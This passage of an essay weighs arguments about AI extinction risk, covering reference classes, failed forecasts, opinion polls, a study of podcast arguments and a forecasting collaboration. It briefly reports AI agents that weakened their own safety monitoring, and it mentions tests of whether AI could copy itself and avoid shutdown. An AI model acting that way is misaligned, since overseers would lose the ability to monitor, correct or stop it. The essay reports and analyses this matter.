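Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 applies only if Jack already knows the chance of an eruption. If someone told Jack that the chance was 50% per period, he should expect to find eruptions in only 9% of past periods, because he is alive. But Jack has to infer the chance, and his survival is part of the evidence. People would have only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of surviving 20 periods if the chance of an eruption were 50% per period, compared with an 18% chance if it were 9%. Jack's existence is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare, which cancels out the bias.

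An example from medical research illustrates the disagreement. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence that the diet is healthy. But if a researcher picked ten young people at random and they all lived to 100 on that diet, this would be good evidence that it is healthy. On Thomas's view, humanity's survival is more like that of the people picked at random.

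I find no flaw in the comparison between Jack and Jill that would justify the factor of 5.5, but the comparison depends on a contested view about what people can learn from the fact that they exist.

Technology's clean record is real evidence, and people who fear AI can't dismiss it as survivorship bias.

The evidence is thin, though, because technologies powerful enough to threaten everybody have existed for less than a century, and capable AI agents for only a few years. Humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is stronger evidence about natural hazards. Thomas discusses a calculation that if these hazards had a 7 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million.

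### Tool, weapon or new species?

The estimates from Laplace's rule assume that AI belongs in the same reference class as earlier technologies. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and the choice of class can matter more than the arithmetic.

In 2023 Tyler Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels at the outset, that extinction from AI is only one of many distant possibilities, and that we should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but few would conclude it was harmless.

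Alexander then offered two competing base rates. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, he wrote, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". The 100% figure is weak even as a base rate, because when one species gradually evolves into another, the new species need not have killed the old one. Alexander used it to show that base rates alone can't settle the question, and his own estimate of the risk was 33%.

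The best reason to group AI with tools is that companies design it, train it to be useful, sell it and can withdraw it. Freitas-Groff thinks AI may fit most obviously into the class of past inventions. But unlike any steam engine, OpenAI's agents made plans and weakened their own safety monitoring.

AI also resembles weapons, because people can use it to attack one another and countries fear falling behind their rivals. In this respect, the closest precedent is the history of nuclear weapons, with its treaties, inspections and narrow escapes. The comparison fits less well for AI that does office work, and AI, unlike a bomb, could choose its own targets.

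The doomsday threat theory predicts an agent that outcompetes people. The class that best matches this prediction is more capable species, and Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight, although it seems a strange class for a commercial product. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. The average is about 6% over the eight living species of great apes, including humans, and about 0.1% over some 450 species of primates. Also, none of the animals that faced a more capable species had designed it, the way people design AI.

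Someone who can't choose between the classes can combine their risks. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will behave like earlier inventions, with a 2% risk of extinction, and a 20% chance that it will behave like a new species, with a 50% risk. The total risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11.6%. If the risk from a new species is 6% instead, the total is only 2.8%.

Freitas-Groff thinks reference classes are still useful despite this disagreement, because some fit better than others and comparing them shows which assumption a high estimate depends on. Across all the classes, the estimated chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control averaged about 16% to 26%. These rough figures support concern about AI, more about lost control than about extinction,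 but they fall far short of the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

People who argue that AI is not an ordinary technology are claiming that this time is different, and optimists reply that people have said so before. Those earlier claims have a mixed record. Pauling, Myrdal and their co-signatories made one about automation in 1964, and were wrong about jobs. Physicists who said it about the atomic bomb were right that a single weapon could now destroy a city.

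It is more useful to ask why an earlier fear did not come true and whether the same reason applies to AI. Mechanisation did not end human work, partly because machines could do only some tasks, and that may not remain true of AI. Railways became safe because people survived the crashes and learned from them, which would not be possible after an AI disaster that killed everyone.

### Failed forecasts of doom

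People who expect superintelligence have also made many bad forecasts. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argues that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky because his forecasting record is mixed at best and he tends to express dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel's examples include Yudkowsky's early predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010.

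Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and was very young when he made the nanotechnology forecast. A defender also points out that he called the date for AGI "only a guess" and gave a range of 2005 to 2020. These are fair excuses for a wrong date, but someone with a history of overconfidence should expect others to discount a new claim of near-certainty. That history does not refute the arguments about agents and their goals, which Carlsmith also makes while assigning much lower probabilities.

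The earlier tests apply to these forecasts too. Every past prediction that humanity would soon end has failed. Nobody would have survived to record a success, but if Thomas is right, the failures still count as evidence. How much they should count depends on how confident each forecaster was.

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander compares two theories that start out equally likely. One gives each new step a 2% chance of disaster, and the other gives it no chance. After three steps without a disaster, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If the first theory had given each step a 90% chance of disaster, its probability would have fallen to 0.1%. A forecaster who repeatedly warns of a small risk therefore loses little credibility when nothing happens, but one who repeatedly says disaster is almost certain should lose nearly all of it.

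Alexander also imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it without harm, ignores similar warnings about 250 mg and 500 mg, then takes 1,000 mg and dies. The earlier warnings were not failed forecasts, because the doctor had said only that nobody knew whether each dose was safe. Alexander thinks the same is true of people who urged caution about one generation of AI models and then about the next, larger one.

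This defence applies to only some repeated warnings. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so each increase brings the patient closer to danger. Alexander contrasts this with someone who predicts a dictatorship before every election, although the risk does not rise from one election to the next. AI is more like the drug because it keeps becoming more capable, and the break-ins of 2026 show that later models can do harm that earlier ones could not. But people still disagree about whether any level of capability would be fatal to humanity, whereas the story of the doctor depends on there being a fatal dose.

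A warning that gives no date or probability can't be proved wrong, so its author deserves no credit for accuracy. Yudkowsky generally declines to say when superintelligence will arrive, and until somebody builds it, nobody can test the claim that it would kill everyone. *AI 2027* is easier to judge because it gives dates for a series of events before any catastrophe, and readers will soon be able to check many of them.

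## Opinion surveys and the sources of disagreement

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, so people on both sides point out how many others agree with them. Surveys cannot settle who is right, but they show how common each attitude is, as long as readers check who answered, when, and exactly what was asked. A few researchers have also tried to find out what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

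### AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of people who work on AI. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2024 round, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

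The 2023 round shows how much the wording matters. Each researcher received one of three versions of the question about extinction, which asked about future AI advances in general, advances within the next 100 years, or humans failing to control advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the version. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general but 10% for a failure of control. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but mentioning a specific scenario seems to have doubled the median estimate.

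Summaries of the same answers can also sound very different. On the general question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Many respondents chose exactly 10%, a round number, and they count toward "at least 10%" but not "more than 10%". The headline figures from 2023 and 2024 are therefore not enough on their own to conclude that researchers became more worried.

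An audience at Harvard gave far higher answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range before the event. These respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction from AI. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, after AI had improved considerably.

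Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know these concepts least well. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people worry more once they learn the arguments about AI's dangers or whether people who aren't worried don't bother to read them.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which over half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The question was about policy, so respondents could favour this because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, even if they think extinction very unlikely.

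### The American public

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. A CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

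The share of Americans who fear for human survival depends heavily on the question. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and its results, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), were widely reported as showing that 73% were concerned. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey that asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers a similar question answered by 3,008 registered voters.

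| Poll | Date | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 35% somewhat, 38% very |
| YouGov, cited by SmarterArticles | October 2025 | Likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The question about concern is the easiest to answer yes to. A person who puts the risk at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, just as a parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child's illness is fatal. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

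The two questions about likelihood are more similar, yet the earlier poll's figure is almost twice the later one. Americans were hardly becoming less worried over those months, so the gap probably has more to do with the wording, the answer options and the samples. YouGov also draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves such polls out of a comparison of five surveys because they can be badly biased. In one example Roser gives, 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

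Asking the same question of the same kind of sample gives better evidence of change. In 2021, about twice as many people told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI as said they were more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the figures were 52% and 9%, a ratio of more than five to one. Pew changed its introduction to the question slightly in between, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

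Some survey answers barely change when the response options do. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll that let people choose "not sure", and 16% did. More people chose "about right" or "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll, described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in one poll and 64% in the other.

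Fear of AI can be widespread without being a priority for voters. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters named AI and expected extinction, while a quarter expected extinction but did not name AI. Some in this larger group may think the danger is far off or that voting won't affect it, and others may have agreed with the statement about extinction without much thought. Most people also keep using AI. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

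Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton reported more positive attitudes to AI in *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism* (2025), a study of those attitudes and the traits that shape them. The people they surveyed leaned towards optimism and tended to reject the idea that AI would cause a catastrophe. They answered before the warnings and break-ins of 2026. People who think about AI mainly as a useful product may also give more optimistic answers than people whom a pollster has just asked about human survival.

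Attitudes may also be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reported that, in a poll from around the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Because the polls asked different questions, the results are consistent with a widening gap but don't prove it.

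### Other countries and China

Americans' attitudes to AI differ from those in much of the world. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos has usually asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both, whereas Pew asks which is stronger. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar division, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more afraid of what it would do. Familiarity seems to have reassured people about earlier technologies, but it has not reassured people in these countries about AI.

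China is among the most optimistic countries about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Many Chinese adults have seen technology transform their living standards, and the government strongly promotes AI. But Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a national priority. The question was also about products, so the answers do not show that Chinese people have considered the possibility of extinction and dismissed it.

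Some Chinese thinkers take that possibility very seriously. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is best known for reviving the ancient political idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". His essays on AI distinguish near-term worries, such as unemployment and new weapons, from the distant worry of superintelligence. Zhao thinks the decisive step would come if a machine became aware of itself and could examine and rewrite its own rules. It would then be a new kind of subject, with no reason to put humans first. He also doubts that making AI more like people would help, because human desires are already dangerous.

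Zhao's argument requires machines to have selves. Carlsmith's power-seeking AI needs to plan and to understand its situation, but it need not be self-aware in any deeper sense. A reader who thinks machines will never have selves could therefore reject Zhao's argument but would still have to answer Carlsmith's.

### Sorting the arguments on a podcast

Surveys record people's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. In *Why They Disagree*, last revised in September 2026, the organisation researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to trace that reasoning using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Guests on the podcast talk for two or three hours, often about AI.

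Language models did most of the reading. They summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises supporting them. At each step, DeepSeek and Claude models worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. The models sorted the premises into five types:

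- A factual premise describes the present or past. LeCun, for example, told Fridman that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.
- A forecast concerns the future, such as LeCun's expectation that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as the systems trying to manipulate them.
- A causal premise links a cause to an effect. LeCun thinks such an assistant would block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
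- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad, as when the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that real human company is preferable to a machine's.
- A definitional premise settles what counts as what. Yampolskiy treats permanent control of superintelligence as a kind of perpetual motion machine.

Speakers leave many premises unstated, especially values and definitions, so the models also added the premises an argument needed to make sense. About 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one added premise.

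Koçak and colleagues then compared arguments from guests who had mostly never debated each other. They paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, which gave 9,222 pairs. They removed 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, and the models classified the two conclusions as contradictory in 82% of the rest.

For each contradictory pair, the models searched for the premises that clashed and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was resolved. For instance, two people who disagree about whether AI will improve suddenly may also disagree about whether regulators will have time to act, and resolving the first disagreement could resolve the second.

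People use some types of premise more than others, so the raw totals would be misleading. The researchers therefore calculated how often each type would appear among the disagreements if disagreement were proportional to use.

| Premise type | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share expected from how often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
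| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The guests therefore disagreed mainly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less than expected about current facts or what would be desirable. In their causal arguments, pessimists most often described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals had no place for humans. Optimists argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that a designed machine would lack dangerous drives.

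### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and new methods to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting advantage and good AI systems can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be enough to cause extinction. He compares permanent safety to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, while the program rewrites itself and hostile people interfere with it.

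The analysis traces their dispute to three disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that nobody survives. The models labelled the third disagreement factual, but it is about which reference class to choose, and no new fact about the past would resolve it. This suggests that the boundaries between the types of disagreement are less firm than percentages given to a decimal place imply.

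LeCun and Yampolskiy may also contradict each other less than it appears. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Both can be true, as they are for air travel. Yampolskiy's standard is relevant when a single failure is final, because small risks accumulate. With a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years would be about 63%. LeCun could accept this calculation and reply that the yearly risk will fall as engineers learn.

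### Jobs and companionship

The same method gave different results for other disputes about AI. On jobs, 47.8% of root disagreements were about forecasts, against an expected 18.9%. Optimists expected new work to replace the old, as it had before, while pessimists thought machines able to do mental work would break that pattern. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without new policies. They also differ over values, because Dalio thinks a change can be good on average and still call for urgent help for the people it hurts.

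Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs on AI companions contained a contradiction. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman argues that feeling less lonely with a machine is not the good that people want from one another. He doesn't dispute her measurements, and no experiment on loneliness would settle his objection. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in this debate than in the other two, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, the difference could be due to chance.

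These contrasts are probably the study's most useful result, because they show which disputes could narrow with evidence. Disagreements about forecasts should shrink as events unfold, and researchers can test some causal claims, for example by giving successive models the same opportunities to escape control.

### How far to trust the method

The study has several weaknesses. Fridman chooses the guests, who are mostly scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs and may share values that other people don't. A podcast with more trade unionists, religious leaders or successionists might have produced many more clashes over values. The researchers also analysed what people said in public, which may not reflect how they came to their beliefs. People discussing their views face to face might have cleared up some disagreements and discovered others.

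The reliance on language models is a further difficulty. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, a clear improvement on an earlier version. But the models had also written the summaries, so the check could miss points that a summary left out, and it did not cover the later steps of matching premises and finding roots. All the models come from companies with an interest in how people see AI, though nothing in the results suggests that this affected them.

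Finally, the finding that values play a small part applies to conclusions about how dangerous AI is. Values could still matter a great deal to decisions about whether to build it. In Jones's model, people who agree on every probability can want opposite policies.

### When sceptics and worriers meet

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In this "adversarial collaboration", the two groups spent about two months reading each other's arguments, debating and searching for questions whose answers would change their minds.

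Neither group changed its forecast much. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The question expected to narrow this gap most was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

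By the end, each group could describe the other's position well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. Many sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that catastrophes on this scale are extremely rare. The worried group doubted that this pattern applied to AI. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or some other terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

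The results support Koçak and colleagues on an important point, since FRI also found that forecasts and causal beliefs mattered more than moral differences. The podcast guests may have left their moral differences unspoken, but months of close argument would probably have brought out any such differences among FRI's participants. FRI wanted the participants to learn from each other, whereas the podcast study maps the arguments for onlookers who haven't made up their minds.

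FRI has also checked forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more, which weakens the sceptics' claim to better judgment about AI. But it does not vindicate the other side, because people who forecast the near term well were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

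FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks specialists for forecasts at regular intervals, so that people can later check who was right. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reported that the experts gave on average a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance to slow progress. A reader objected that this misreported the answers. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match, and an expected share of votes is not a probability. If they were all certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, they would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

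### Temperament and faith

Temperament, such as how anxious or cheerful someone is, probably has some influence on views about AI, and Guingrich and Graziano looked for links between traits and those views. But temperament does not explain why the same people, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, are optimistic about nuclear power and pessimistic about superintelligence. Nor would it show who is right, since an anxious person may notice a real danger before others do and also see many that aren't there.

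Others see the doomsday theory as a religion in disguise. In the 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that belief in an all-powerful machine resembles faith in a coming apocalypse, and that people may judge it partly by its outward features, not only by its arguments. If strangers in robes come to the door with an elaborate argument for joining their commune, most people feel entitled to refuse without finding the error in it. This is a sensible rule for someone with little time, but a poor way to decide whether a claim is true, because a true warning about an asteroid would also predict catastrophe and ask people to change their lives.

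The comparison raises the question of whether believers ignore contrary evidence. In FRI's experiment, the worried group changed its estimate slightly and the sceptics barely changed theirs, so both sides were stubborn. Optimism can also take a religious form, as in the hope that technology will free the mind from the body.

### Money and motives

People voiced suspicion of commercial motives more loudly in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Alexander identifies three versions of this suspicion. The companies might be advertising their products by implying that an AI that could kill everyone must also be clever enough for office work. They might want to distract people from more immediate harms, such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies frighten governments into adopting rules that only a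 few large firms can meet.

Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, so anyone who dismisses views because they are profitable has to dismiss his too.

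This is good evidence that many of the fears are sincere. But Alexander goes too far in calling all three stories "clearly false", because a sincere company can still prefer the rules that suit it best. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Such limits would restrain the signatories' own employers, which simple greed does not easily explain, but they could also help those employers by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

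Optimists face the matching accusation that industry funds the backlash against people who want AI regulated. Some of that funding is public. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other side also has wealthy supporters, including Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report. Funding helps explain which arguments people hear most often, but it doesn't show that the people making those arguments believe them because of the money.

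A person's motive affects how far we should take their word, not whether what they say is true. A mechanic who says your brakes are worn out will earn money from replacing them. If the mechanic would say so whatever the state of the brakes, you learn nothing from the statement, but the brakes could still be worn out. To find out, you could look at them or ask another mechanic.

In the AI debate, motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's premises or LeCun's, so it doesn't matter who funded them. But when a company describes how an unreleased model behaved in the company's internal tests, the public has to rely on its word. In such cases, independent testers with access to the model are more useful than speculation about the company's intentions.

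### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested at least part of the claim about distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If fear of extinction crowds out other concerns, people who had read about catastrophe should have cared less about present harms.

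The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Quinnipiac's respondents had similar priorities in 2026. Many feared for human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others.

The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed supply of worry, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. The critics of the 2023 pause letter feared that legislators and funders would neglect present harms, and reading a few headlines in an online survey is very different from drafting a law. To test that fear, researchers would need to track how parliaments spend their time and how funders award research grants over several years.
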